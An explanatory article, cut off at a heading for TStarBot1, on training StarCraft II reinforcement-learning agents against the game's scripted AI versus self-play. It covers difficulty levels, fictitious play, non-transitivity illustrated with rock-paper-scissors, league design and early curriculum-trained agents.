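# Training StarCraft II agents against the built-in AI or against their own past versions

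## StarCraft II, its scripted opponents and the two ways of training

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. In its standard form, two players, each with a base and an army, fight over one map and act continuously instead of taking turns. Since 2017, researchers have used the game to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. The agent needs opponents for a very large number of games, and humans are too slow and too few to provide them. It therefore trains against either the game's scripted computer player, known as the built-in AI, or copies of itself, and the choice of opponent affects what it learns.

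### The game

Each player first picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Opanowicz (2021) explains in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* that both sides then start with a single base and the same number of workers, usually at opposite ends of the map. The workers gather minerals and gas, which players need for everything else: more workers, more bases, buildings that produce soldiers, and research that unlocks stronger soldiers. Every base eventually runs out of resources, so both players must expand in a long game.

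Most of the strategy comes from choosing whether to spend minerals on workers or soldiers. A player who invests heavily in the economy will have the larger army in ten minutes, but may lose before then if the opponent attacks in three. A player who attacks early and fails is left with the poorer economy. Players call managing the economy and army production "macro", and controlling individual units in a fight "micro".

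A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, though the losing side often leaves the game before that. The game is a draw if neither player builds anything, destroys anything or collects any resources for about six minutes.

A "fog of war" hides enemy units from each player unless one of the player's own units is close enough to see them, so players have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing. The opponent can hide buildings or fake one plan and carry out another.

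Games between humans last about 11 minutes on average, or 15,000 internal steps of the game engine, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 1.4 million recorded games. Keeping only the steps at which a player acted made the sequences twelve times shorter, which still leaves over a thousand decisions per player and game. The number of options at each decision depends on how one counts. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, estimate roughly 10^8 for point-and-click commands on a low-resolution screen. Mathieu and colleagues estimate about 10^26 for an interface in which a single action can address any subset of the player's units, compared with 18 options in Atari games, an older test for reinforcement learning.

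The rules also change over time. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes* list a cut in starting workers from 12 to 8 and dozens of changes to individual units. Agents from different years have therefore played somewhat different games, so their results against the same opponent are not exactly comparable.

### The built-in AI

The built-in AI follows rules that Blizzard's developers wrote by hand, and it does not learn from the games it plays. It has ten difficulty levels. *TSTARBOTS* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) lists all ten by number and name, and *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) gives an approximate human equivalent for each. The equivalents refer to the leagues in Blizzard's online player rankings, which are, from lowest to highest, Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master and Grandmaster.

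| Level | Name in the game | Name in the programming interface | Human league, after Wu and Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very Easy | VeryEasy | low Bronze |
| 2 | Easy | Easy | mid Bronze |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | high Bronze |
| 4 | Hard | MediumHard | low Silver |
| 5 | Harder | Hard | mid Silver |
| 6 | Very Hard | Harder | high Silver |
| 7 | Elite | VeryHard | low Gold |
| 8 | Cheater (Vision) | CheatVision | mid Gold |
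| 9 | Cheater (Resources) | CheatMoney | high Gold |
| 10 | Cheater (Insane) | CheatInsane | low Platinum |

The two columns use "Very Hard" for different levels, which can mislead anyone who compares papers. It is level 6 in the game but the seventh setting in the programming interface, through which a researcher's software starts a match. The interface's list of settings, shown in Docs.rs' *Enum sc2_proto::sc2api::Difficulty*, does not include the name "Elite". When Mathieu and colleagues test their agents against the "very_hard" bot and describe it as the strongest without unfair advantages, they mean the bot that the game calls Elite. *AVA* (2025) also uses the Elite bot as its standard opponent, under the name "difficulty level 7 (VeryHard)". Sun and colleagues use the game's names, so their Very Hard is level 6.

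The built-in AI is still scripted at levels 8 to 10, but it breaks the rules that bind a human player. According to the StarCraft Wiki, the level 8 AI can see the opponent's units through the fog of war. The level 9 AI also collects extra resources later in the game, and the level 10 AI collects them from the start. The wiki lists the bonus as 2 extra minerals or gas per worker trip. Opanowicz mentions double the normal income, which would be considerably more, since a worker normally carries 5 minerals.

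*AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of the agent of that name, puts the Elite bot at "around gold level for a human player". Opanowicz reports that some players estimate Silver or Gold, and that this means the top 60 to 70% of regular players, so most people who play regularly are at least as good. For level 10, Sun and colleagues cite forum discussions that place it between Platinum and Diamond, somewhat above Wu and Hu's figure. These are all estimates rather than measurements, and Wu and Hu's column seems to follow a rule of thumb, since it rises by exactly a third of a league per level. But the estimates agree well enough on the main point, which is that an agent can beat the strongest fair level every time and still be far from expert play.

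Researchers use the built-in AI for reasons that Vinyals and colleagues gave in 2017: it plays far better than chance, runs fast on little computing power, and gives everyone the same baseline. They also noted that because it follows rules, its strategies are "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable". Still, Wu and Hu list five styles that it can play: an early rush, an attack timed for a moment of advantage, a build-up of economy and technology before any serious fighting, long-term economic growth, and an air force. A human opponent, however, can mix these plans and change them in response to what the other side does.

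The built-in AI is still used as a benchmark, including for programs that never trained against it. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a controller in which the language model GPT-6 sets the plans and a faster model picks the individual actions. It won both of its games against level 7 and lost its only game against level 8. Ma and colleagues consider two games too few to estimate a win rate.

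### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ. The network takes in what the agent can observe at time t, written s_t, and assigns a probability π_θ(a | s_t) to each possible action a. The agent draws an action according to these probabilities, the game moves on, and at some point the agent receives a reward, which is a number. In StarCraft II the natural reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and 0 at every moment before the game ends.

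Training adjusts θ so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onward:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes distant rewards count a little less. If one ignores the discount, the expected return at the start of a game is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Sun and colleagues, when they compute an agent's win rate, count a draw as half a win, and with that convention

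win rate = (1 + expected return) / 2.

Maximising the reward therefore means maximising the win rate only against the particular opponent in the training games.

The difficulty is that one number at the end has to pass judgement on a thousand or more decisions. Many methods deal with this through a value estimate, v_θ(s_t), which is the network's own forecast of the return from the current position. In the simplest version of the method that Vinyals and colleagues used, each action contributes a change of weights in the direction

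(G_t − v_θ(s_t)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The first factor, the surprise, is how much better the game went than the value estimate predicted. The second is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable. If the agent wins from a position that the value estimate rated as even, the surprise is +1, and every later action it took from positions with that rating becomes slightly more likely, including the bad ones. If it loses, the same actions become less likely. Good actions become more likely overall only after a great many games, which is why agents need to play so many.

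The agent can learn only from games whose outcome is uncertain. If it always wins or always loses, the forecast settles at +1 or −1 respectively, the surprise is zero, and the agent stops learning.

### A fixed opponent and a moving one

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard distinction between single-agent and multi-agent reinforcement learning. In the single-agent case, an agent that takes action a in state s reaches state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). In a game with several players, the next state depends on all the players' actions. With two players, the probability becomes P(s′ | s, a, b), where b is the opponent's action.

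Now let the opponent be the built-in AI, and let μ(b | s) be the probability that its script picks action b. Averaging over what the script might do gives

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

and since μ never changes, neither does P_μ. The two-player game has turned into a single-agent problem. For the agent the opponent is now part of the environment, on a par with the terrain of the map. A definite target exists, too: the best response to μ, meaning the policy with the highest expected return against that one script. The same holds if the researchers mix several levels of the built-in AI, because a fixed mixture is still fixed. Training may or may not reach the best response, but it always pulls in the same direction. What the best response does against a different opponent is left entirely open. It may rest on sound play, or on some blunder that the script repeats in every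 game.

When the opponent is a copy of the agent, μ becomes π_θ, the policy being trained. Each weight update then changes the opponent, and therefore the environment, so training has no fixed target. An attack that beat an earlier copy may fail against the current one, which has learned to defend. The value estimate also goes out of date, because it predicts results against the earlier opponent.

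An agent that trains against a copy of itself always faces an opponent of equal skill. It wins about half its games however much it improves, so it can keep learning from them. An agent that trains against the Elite bot may eventually win 99 games in 100, and by then it has almost nothing left to learn from them. But because an agent playing its own copy wins about half the time whether it is a beginner or a champion, its win rate in training doesn't show whether it is getting stronger. Measuring its progress requires an outside test, often games against the built-in AI.

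"Self-play" covers several arrangements. In naive self-play, the agent plays only its current self. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October report on the finished agent, describes forgetting as the main danger of this method. The agent keeps improving against itself but loses the ability to beat earlier versions, and it can end up cycling through the same strategies. The usual remedy is to save frozen copies of the agent's network during training, called snapshots, and bring them back later as opponents. Each snapshot is as fixed as the built-in AI, but it plays better, and researchers can easily produce any number of them. Fictitious self-play, for instance, draws its opponents evenly from all past versions. A league, of which AlphaStar's is the best known, consists of the stored snapshots, the agents still in training, and the rules that decide who plays whom.

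Two copies of an untrained network would learn little from playing each other, so many projects start self-play from a supervised agent, a network trained only to imitate recorded human games. Blizzard has made about 20 million such recordings public, according to Mathieu and colleagues.

For the outside measure, researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player has a number R, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

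probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Players with equal Elo ratings have even chances of winning, while a 200-point lead gives the higher-rated player about a 76% chance and a 400-point lead about 91%. Blizzard's ladder uses a similar scale, the matchmaking rating (MMR), which runs roughly from 0 to 7,000. Mathieu and colleagues note that an MMR of 3,500 is enough for the top 22% of players in their recordings. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so an Elo rating from a laboratory's own league does not by itself show how strong an agent would be on the human ladder. A single rating per player also assumes that whoever beats the stronger player will beat the weaker one too. This does not always hold in StarCraft II, whose strategies Mathieu and colleagues describe as non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can still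 beat A.

### The baseline agents of 2017

Research on learning agents for the full game of StarCraft II starts with a paper by Vinyals and colleagues, a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and Blizzard. The paper introduced the StarCraft II Learning Environment, a free set of tools that let a program observe the game and give commands, and reported how well standard methods of the time performed.

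The full-game test was fairly easy. The agents played Terran against Terran on one map, Abyssal Reef, against level 1 of the built-in AI. Games that reached 30 minutes ended in a tie. The researchers tried three network designs: one from earlier work on Atari games, one that preserves the spatial layout of the screen through all its layers, and one that adds memory to the second design. They trained each design 100 times with randomly chosen settings, for 600 million steps per run. The agents acted about 180 times a minute, a reasonable pace for an intermediate player.

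No agent learned to win a single game. The most successful one avoided losing by flying its Terran buildings out of the enemy's reach until time ran out, which earned a reward of 0 instead of −1. Vinyals and colleagues also tried using the game's running score as the reward. This score counts each player's resources in hand, research, and living units and buildings, so it gives the agent feedback throughout the game instead of once per game. Most agents trained this way settled into leaving their first workers to mine and building nothing, because almost any other behaviour at first interrupts the mining and lowers the score.

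The agents never won by chance, so the win/loss reward had no wins to reinforce. The choice of opponent was not to blame, because the game has no opponent easier than level 1, and copies of such agents would presumably have mined until the time limit when playing each other. The agents needed a way to reach their first few wins, and the same paper pointed to one. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players in 800,000 recorded human games. When it played, it built armies, which the agents trained by reinforcement on the full game had not managed to do. They proposed starting from such a network and then improving it by reinforcement learning. Two years later, DeepMind wrote in its October report that without prior knowledge, even a strong self-play system would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies in so large a space of actions.

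The first release of the environment, in 2017, allowed full games only against the built-in AI, so agents could not train by self-play. Vinyals and colleagues listed this among the environment's simplifications, along with the reduced screen and the game waiting while the agent computes, and left self-play to a future version.

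## The two ways of training compared in rock-paper-scissors

StarCraft II is too large for anyone to calculate where either kind of training leads. For rock-paper-scissors, the calculation fits on a page, and the game is non-transitive, which is the property that causes most of the difficulty. Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper, and Rock beats Scissors. A win again counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A policy is three probabilities, one for each move.

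### A fixed opponent, then a moving one

Suppose the opponent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, and never changes. Like the built-in AI, it has a habit that a learner can exploit. The three moves earn on average:

- Rock: ½ · 0 + ¼ · (−1) + ¼ · (+1) = 0
- Paper: ½ · (+1) + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · (−1) = +¼
- Scissors: ½ · (−1) + ¼ · (+1) + ¼ · 0 = −¼

Against this opponent, a policy that plays Paper with probability p and Scissors with probability s earns (p − s)/4 on average. This is largest when p = 1, so the best response is to play Paper every time rather than mix moves. A learner that keeps improving against this opponent will settle on that policy, which has a win rate of 62.5%, counting draws as half. However, the policy loses every game to a player who always chooses Scissors.

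In this game, a policy's exploitability is the average score of the best response to it. The fixed opponent has an exploitability of ¼. The learner that trained against it ends up with an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, so it is much easier to beat than the opponent it trained against. A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, but it gains nothing from the fixed opponent's bias toward Rock. Which policy is better depends on the opponents the agent will face after training.

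If the learner plays itself, starting from Rock, and each new policy trains until it finds the best response to the previous one, the second policy is Paper, the third is Scissors, and the fourth is Rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor in every game, so a researcher who checked only those results would see steady progress. A real network changes in small steps instead of jumping from one pure move to the next, but training against its current self pushes it around the same cycle. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace this failure to naive self-play's assumption that any policy beating the latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

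### Training against every past policy

George Brown proposed a different rule, fictitious play, in 1951. Each player chooses the best response to all of the opponent's past moves, weighted equally. Brown's original version updated the players' beliefs in a slightly different order from the modern one (Berger, 2005). When a learner trains against itself, the past moves are a pool of its stored policies. In the table, the pool starts with a single Rock, and each step adds the best response to the pool. If two moves score equally, the learner picks the one that comes first in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors.

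| Step | Pool before the step (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Best response | Pool shares after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | Paper | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | Paper | 33%, 67%, 0% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | Paper (tie) | 25%, 75%, 0% |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | −3/4 | +1/4 | +1/2 | Scissors | 20%, 60%, 20% |
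| 5 | 1, 3, 1 | −2/5 | 0 | +2/5 | Scissors | 17%, 50%, 33% |
| 6 | 1, 3, 2 | −1/6 | −1/6 | +1/3 | Scissors | 14%, 43%, 43% |

Six steps are too few to bring the shares close to a third each, but the shares have started to move that way. Paper rises to 75% and then falls as Scissors catches up. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern for this game and tie rule: one Rock, three Papers, five Scissors, seven Rocks, nine Papers, and so on, each run two longer than the last. A pool of 9k² policies contains 3k² − 2k Rocks, 3k² Papers and 3k² + 2k Scissors. The counts are 1, 3 and 5 in a pool of nine; 280, 300 and 320 in a pool of 900; and 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200 in a pool of 90,000. The exploitability of the whole pool, played as a mixture, is 2/(9k), so it falls tenfold each time the pool grows a hundredfold, from 0.22 to 0.022 to 0.0022.

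### The average converges, the newest policy does not

The equal mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as each strategy being a best response to the others. In a symmetric two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

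Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that Brown's procedure solves every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives the precise result that, from any start and under any tie rule, the players' average strategies eventually come within any chosen distance of the set of equilibria and stay there. If a game has several equilibria, the averages may keep moving among them, and Moon constructs games in which this always happens.

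One-on-one StarCraft II meets the theorem's main condition, because one player's win is the other's loss. In games that don't meet it, fictitious play may never reach equilibrium. According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Lloyd Shapley found such a game in 1964, a variant of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

Robinson's theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t steps, the rate in rock-paper-scissors. Wang found a counterexample with ten moves per player, where the distance shrinks only as t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. In one of its games, with 76 moves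 per player, the distance shrinks as t^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many steps, compared with four times in rock-paper-scissors. These games are artificial, and nothing indicates that StarCraft II resembles them. But a league that trains a few hundred networks can't rely on a guarantee that holds only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

The guarantee also covers only the average. When the pool in the example reaches 90,000 policies, each move's share is within a quarter of a percentage point of one third, but the next 601 best responses are all Rock, and each of them loses every game to Paper. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that in versions of the game with more than three moves, the best responses also cycle through the moves in a fixed order.

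This matters because researchers usually deploy a trained agent as one network, often the newest. To play the average instead, they could draw a stored network at random before every game, or train another network to imitate the whole pool. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) introduced fictitious self-play, which takes the second approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes the method as using reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to the opponents' average play, and supervised learning on the agent's own games to learn the agent's average play. In small poker games, the strategies approached an equilibrium. In work on StarCraft II, "fictitious self-play" generally means only the reinforcement learning half. No theorem guarantees that the last network of a run is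 hard to exploit, although a StarCraft network is less one-sided than a policy that always plays Rock, since it chooses by probabilities and can react to what it scouts.

### Cycling and forgetting

Accounts of self-play often mention cycling and forgetting together, but they have different causes. Cycling comes from the game and the learning rule. The learner in the example returns to Rock because Rock is the best answer to Scissors, and a learner with a perfect memory would do the same. No policy could beat all three moves, because both players choose at the same moment, so neither can react to the other's move.

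Forgetting also depends on the network. A StarCraft II player can scout before choosing a strategy, so one network could in principle learn to stop both an early rush and an air force. Suppose a network has learned both defences, and the current copy it plays against then stops rushing. Defending against rushes then earns no reward, while other training keeps changing the same weights, and eventually the defence stops working. This could happen even in a game without cycles. It can also start a cycle that the game itself does not make necessary, because rushing works again once the defence is gone.

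Stored opponents help with both cycling and forgetting. They slow cycling because the new policy has to do well against the whole history, which moves towards equilibrium as a whole even though the newest policy keeps cycling. They reduce forgetting because the agent keeps practising against old strategies. As long as an old rushing snapshot still turns up as an opponent, the agent loses games when its defence decays, and training on those losses corrects the weights. However, the agent practises against each snapshot less often as the pool grows. With 500 snapshots drawn evenly, each one appears in one game out of 500 on average, and many games go to opponents that the agent already beats every time. AlphaStar's league therefore selects opponents more often when the agent still struggles against them.

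Storing past opponents doesn't prepare an agent for a strategy that none of them has played. If the pool contains only Rock and Paper, Paper looks like the best move. Balduzzi and colleagues note more generally that a policy that seems clearly inferior may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly seen. Scissors entered the table at step 4 because the calculation tries all three moves at every step. A reinforcement learner mostly tries small variations on what it already does, so a pool of a thousand snapshots from one training run may not include a single air attack. The agent is then as unprepared for air attacks as if it had trained against a script that never makes them.

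*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence of this kind of overfitting. Agents trained together in small grid worlds adapted to their particular training partners and generalised poorly to others. The effect grew as the agents could see less of the world, which is a reason to expect it in a game with a fog of war.

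### How to weight the pool

Lanctot and colleagues also put the different training rules into one scheme, called policy-space response oracles. It keeps a set of policies and a table of their scores against each other. In each round, the chosen rule uses the table to assign a weight to each policy, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn with those weights. The new policy then joins the set, and simulated games fill in its row of the table.

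Naive self-play and fictitious play differ only in the weights. Naive self-play puts all the weight on the policy that is currently learning, while fictitious play weights every stored policy equally. A third method, the double oracle algorithm, takes its weights from the Nash equilibrium of the table, treating the stored policies as the only moves in the game. Starting from Rock, its first new policy is Paper. The equilibrium between Rock and Paper is to always play Paper, so the second new policy is Scissors. With all three stored, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats that mix, so the algorithm has solved the game after two rounds of training. Fictitious play produced three identical Papers in its first three rounds, and in StarCraft II each of those would be a separate neural network to train.

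Finding the equilibrium requires the scores of all pairs of policies, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool's size. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against an equilibrium may fail in situations that equilibrium players never create. As a compromise, they give every stored policy at least a small probability of being drawn as an opponent.

### Skill and style

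How much this matters depends on how non-transitive the game is. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between agents can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings gives the result. In the cyclic part, each agent's gains against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others.

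In an example with three agents, A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%. Measured from an even 50%, A scores +25 points against B and −10 against C. A's rating is the average of its scores against all three agents, counting 0 against itself, which comes to +5. The same calculation gives 0 for B and −5 for C. Based on these ratings alone, A would beat B 55% of the time, B would beat C 55%, and A would beat C 60%. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a pure rock-paper-scissors pattern of 20 points in each pairing, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which is why A loses to C more often than not despite having the highest rating.

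In a purely transitive game, the policy that does best against the weakest script is also the best policy overall, so the choice of training opponent doesn't change which policy the agent should learn. A weak fixed opponent is a problem only because the agent soon stops learning from it, and naive self-play solves that problem completely. In a purely cyclic game, neither method makes an agent stronger overall. Balduzzi and colleagues list StarCraft and poker among the games where cycles often arise because players move simultaneously or hide information from each other.

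One study compared four ways of choosing opponents in two strongly cyclic games. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The other game was continuous and also involved dividing limited resources. Each method could call the training routine the same number of times. Naive self-play did worst. Weighting opponents equally and using equilibrium weights worked about equally well. A new rule did best, in which each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains only against those it already beats or ties with. This rule is meant to strengthen what each agent is already good at. If Rock trained against Paper to repair its weakness, it would become more like Scissors, and the pool would lose variety.

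The case against self-play is weaker because the comparison set a single final agent from self-play against whole populations from the other methods. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents that self-play had produced along the way, self-play still came last in the continuous game, though by less, and in Blotto it slightly beat both equal weights and equilibrium weights. Part of a pool's advantage in the comparison evidently came from being able to field many different agents, which doesn't help someone who deploys a single network.

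### How large the pool has to be

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of about equal skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow near the bottom because there are few ways to play badly enough to lose to everyone. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles coexist, each with its own weakness. It narrows again towards perfect play, where styles matter less.

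Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this. If two players can exchange n bits of information before the result is settled, any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies is possible, including a single cycle through all of them. Each strategy signals its own number through harmless moves, reads the opponent's number, and then deliberately wins or loses as the pattern requires. At 60 tiny movements per second, ten minutes of StarCraft allow at least 36,000 bits. Cycles of at least 2^36,000 strategies therefore exist, but they acknowledge that no one would play these strategies. The proof does not show how often a learner that is trying to win will run into cycles.

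The evidence for the shape itself is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about a thousand players for each of several small board games, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players came from search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The first layer contains the players that appear in the equilibrium of the whole group, the second contains those in the equilibrium of the remaining players, and so on. The layers were largest in the middle and small at both ends. Colonel Blotto, a game more often studied by theorists than played, did not have this shape, and its layers kept growing with skill. The StarCraft II data came from the agents of AlphaStar's league, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape in that data may reflect how the league was formed rather than the game.

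The width of the spinning top determines how many opponents a learner needs. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three, a learner that only had to beat the latest policy could cycle from Rock to Paper to Scissors forever without finding it. If the pool contained all three old moves and the new policy had to beat every one of them, only the fourth move would work. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version for games whose strategies form layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy in a lower one. In these games, a pool at least as large as the widest layer the learner still has to pass through guarantees progress, even if the pool discards its oldest member whenever a new one arrives.

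They tested this on the same collections of players. A simulated learner started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of its pool with the weakest player that beat the pool on average, a deliberately pessimistic choice. Learners with small pools got stuck in cycles in all the board games, and those with somewhat larger pools got stuck in cycles at a higher level of play. Above a critical pool size, the learner reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. No pool was large enough for a purely cyclic game, while a purely transitive game needed only one player in the pool.

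If StarCraft II has the same shape, an agent that starts by imitating good human players begins above the widest part and needs a smaller pool of opponents than one that starts from random play. The pool it needs should also shrink as it improves, so old snapshots matter less for progress, though they may still help prevent forgetting. A scripted opponent with a few styles around Gold level would cover only a few of the strategies in the wide part. Nobody can calculate the critical pool size for StarCraft II, because that would require searching the entire game, so the builders of a league have to find a large enough pool by trial and error.

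## Agents that learned by beating the built-in AI level by level

None of the agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in 2017 won a full game, even against level 1 of the built-in AI. A year later, two groups in China, at Nanjing University and the technology company Tencent, had agents that beat the built-in AI at its Elite level in at least nine games out of ten. Both groups trained their agents only against the built-in AI, without starting from a supervised agent. They replaced the game's basic commands with a much shorter list of ready-made actions and used the lower difficulty levels to give the agents their first wins.

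### The Nanjing agent

*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used the first version of DeepMind's interface, which imitates a human's use of a mouse. To construct a building, the agent has to select a worker on the screen, order the building, click on a free spot, and send the worker back to the minerals. A network that begins by clicking at random rarely completes this sequence.

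They therefore searched recordings of expert games for sequences of commands that recur often. The most common one, selecting a worker and sending it to gather minerals, came up 2,711 times. Selecting a worker and having it build a Pylon, which lets a Protoss player support more units, came up 1,298 times. They threw out sequences that only moved the camera or repeated a selection, and wrote code by hand to carry out each of the rest as a macro-action, which the agent can trigger with a single decision. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, reuses these macro-actions and lists ten: one trains workers, two train soldiers, four put up buildings, and the others are attack, retreat and do nothing.

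Three networks share the decisions. Every 8 seconds, a controller uses summary figures such as resources and army size to choose one of two sub-policies. The base network trains units and constructs buildings, and the battle network commands the army. The chosen sub-policy picks one macro-action per second until the controller chooses again. Pang and colleagues stopped every game after 15 minutes, so the controller makes at most about 112 decisions per game, which leaves far fewer decisions to evaluate as good or bad during training.

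The agent also played a smaller version of the game, always as Protoss against Terran on Simple64, a small map. It never built a second base, and its army consisted of two basic types of soldier: the Zealot, which fights at close range, and the Stalker, which shoots.

Pang and colleagues tried three versions of the battle sub-policy:

- The combat rule has only one action, which sends the army to a fixed series of places around the mineral fields, where the enemy's base has to be.
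- The combat network reads the screen and the map as images. It tells the whole army to attack, retreat or do nothing, and aims the order at one of eight points on the screen.
- The mixture model works like the combat network, but when the network picks one particular point, the army follows the fixed series of places instead.

The agent earned rewards for what it built as well as for the game's result. According to *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the 2018 paper, each new unit or building earned a reward as long as the agent had fewer of that type than the experts had on average at the end of their games. Beyond that number, each addition brought a penalty. At the end of the game, the agent received a reward for the result and a penalty for every minute the game had lasted. When the result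 was the only reward, the agent did about as well at low levels but poorly at level 7.

### From level 2 to level 7

Pang and colleagues trained their agent against level 2 of the built-in AI, then level 5 and finally level 7, starting each new level with the network trained on the previous one. Researchers call such an easy-to-hard sequence a curriculum. When the team trained a new network directly against level 7, they found its win rate hard to raise.

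A baseline in the 2022 paper helps explain this. Liu and colleagues found that an agent choosing macro-actions at random won 3% of its games against level 7. They trained in rounds of 100 games, so a new agent would win about three games in its first round, hardly enough to tell which of its actions had helped. An agent wins sooner against level 2, and much of what it learns there, such as building Pylons before the army reaches its size limit, also works against level 7.

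Training was sometimes unstable even though the opponent never changed within a level, because each of the agent's networks was part of the others' environment. If the base network starts producing a different army, the battle network's learned tactics may stop working, and changes in the battle network can disrupt the base network in the same way. This rarely caused trouble at low levels. At level 7, one agent that updated all its networks at once began with a win rate of 20% and was still below 40% after 250 rounds. When the researchers continued from the same weights but updated the networks in turn, the win rate soon rose to 80%. They adopted this method for the high levels, although it takes more games.

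After training at level 7, each version played 100 games against every level, including levels 8 to 10, which it had never trained against. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat rule | 100 | 99 | 94 | 99 | 95 | 88 | 78 | 70 | 73 | 60 |
| Combat network | 98 | 99 | 45 | 47 | 39 | 73 | 66 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
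| Mixture model | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 74 | 71 | 43 |

The mixture model won 93% of its games against the Elite bot. Against the cheating levels it won 74%, 71% and 43%, so what it had learned partly carried over to opponents with extra vision and income. The much cruder combat rule did better at level 10, winning 60%. In samples of 100 games, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of a few points easily could be.

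The combat network won fewer than half its games at levels 3 to 5 but 66% at level 7, even though level 7 is stronger. Draws explain part of this difference, because the network sometimes failed to find the last few enemy buildings. The built-in AI offers to surrender when its position is hopeless, but Liu and colleagues explain that the interface gave the agent no way to accept, so a game the agent had effectively won could run until the time limit. The network's results are still high if draws count as wins. It is unclear why draws were so much more common at the middle levels. The network was last trained at level 7, and it may have learned where that level tends to put its buildings.

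The agent's training led to one simple plan. It produces workers until its mineral fields have almost enough of them, then switches to soldiers and attacks with everything once it has enough. Players call this kind of early mass attack a rush. When the researchers added a bonus of 5 points for every Stalker, the agent instead learned to save up a large group of Stalkers and attack at a chosen moment, which beat level 2. However, the Zealot rush worked better against the high levels, and the final agent kept to it. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues call the plan "single yet powerful" and concede that the agent would struggle against an opponent who expects the rush and knows how to counter it.

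### TStarBot1

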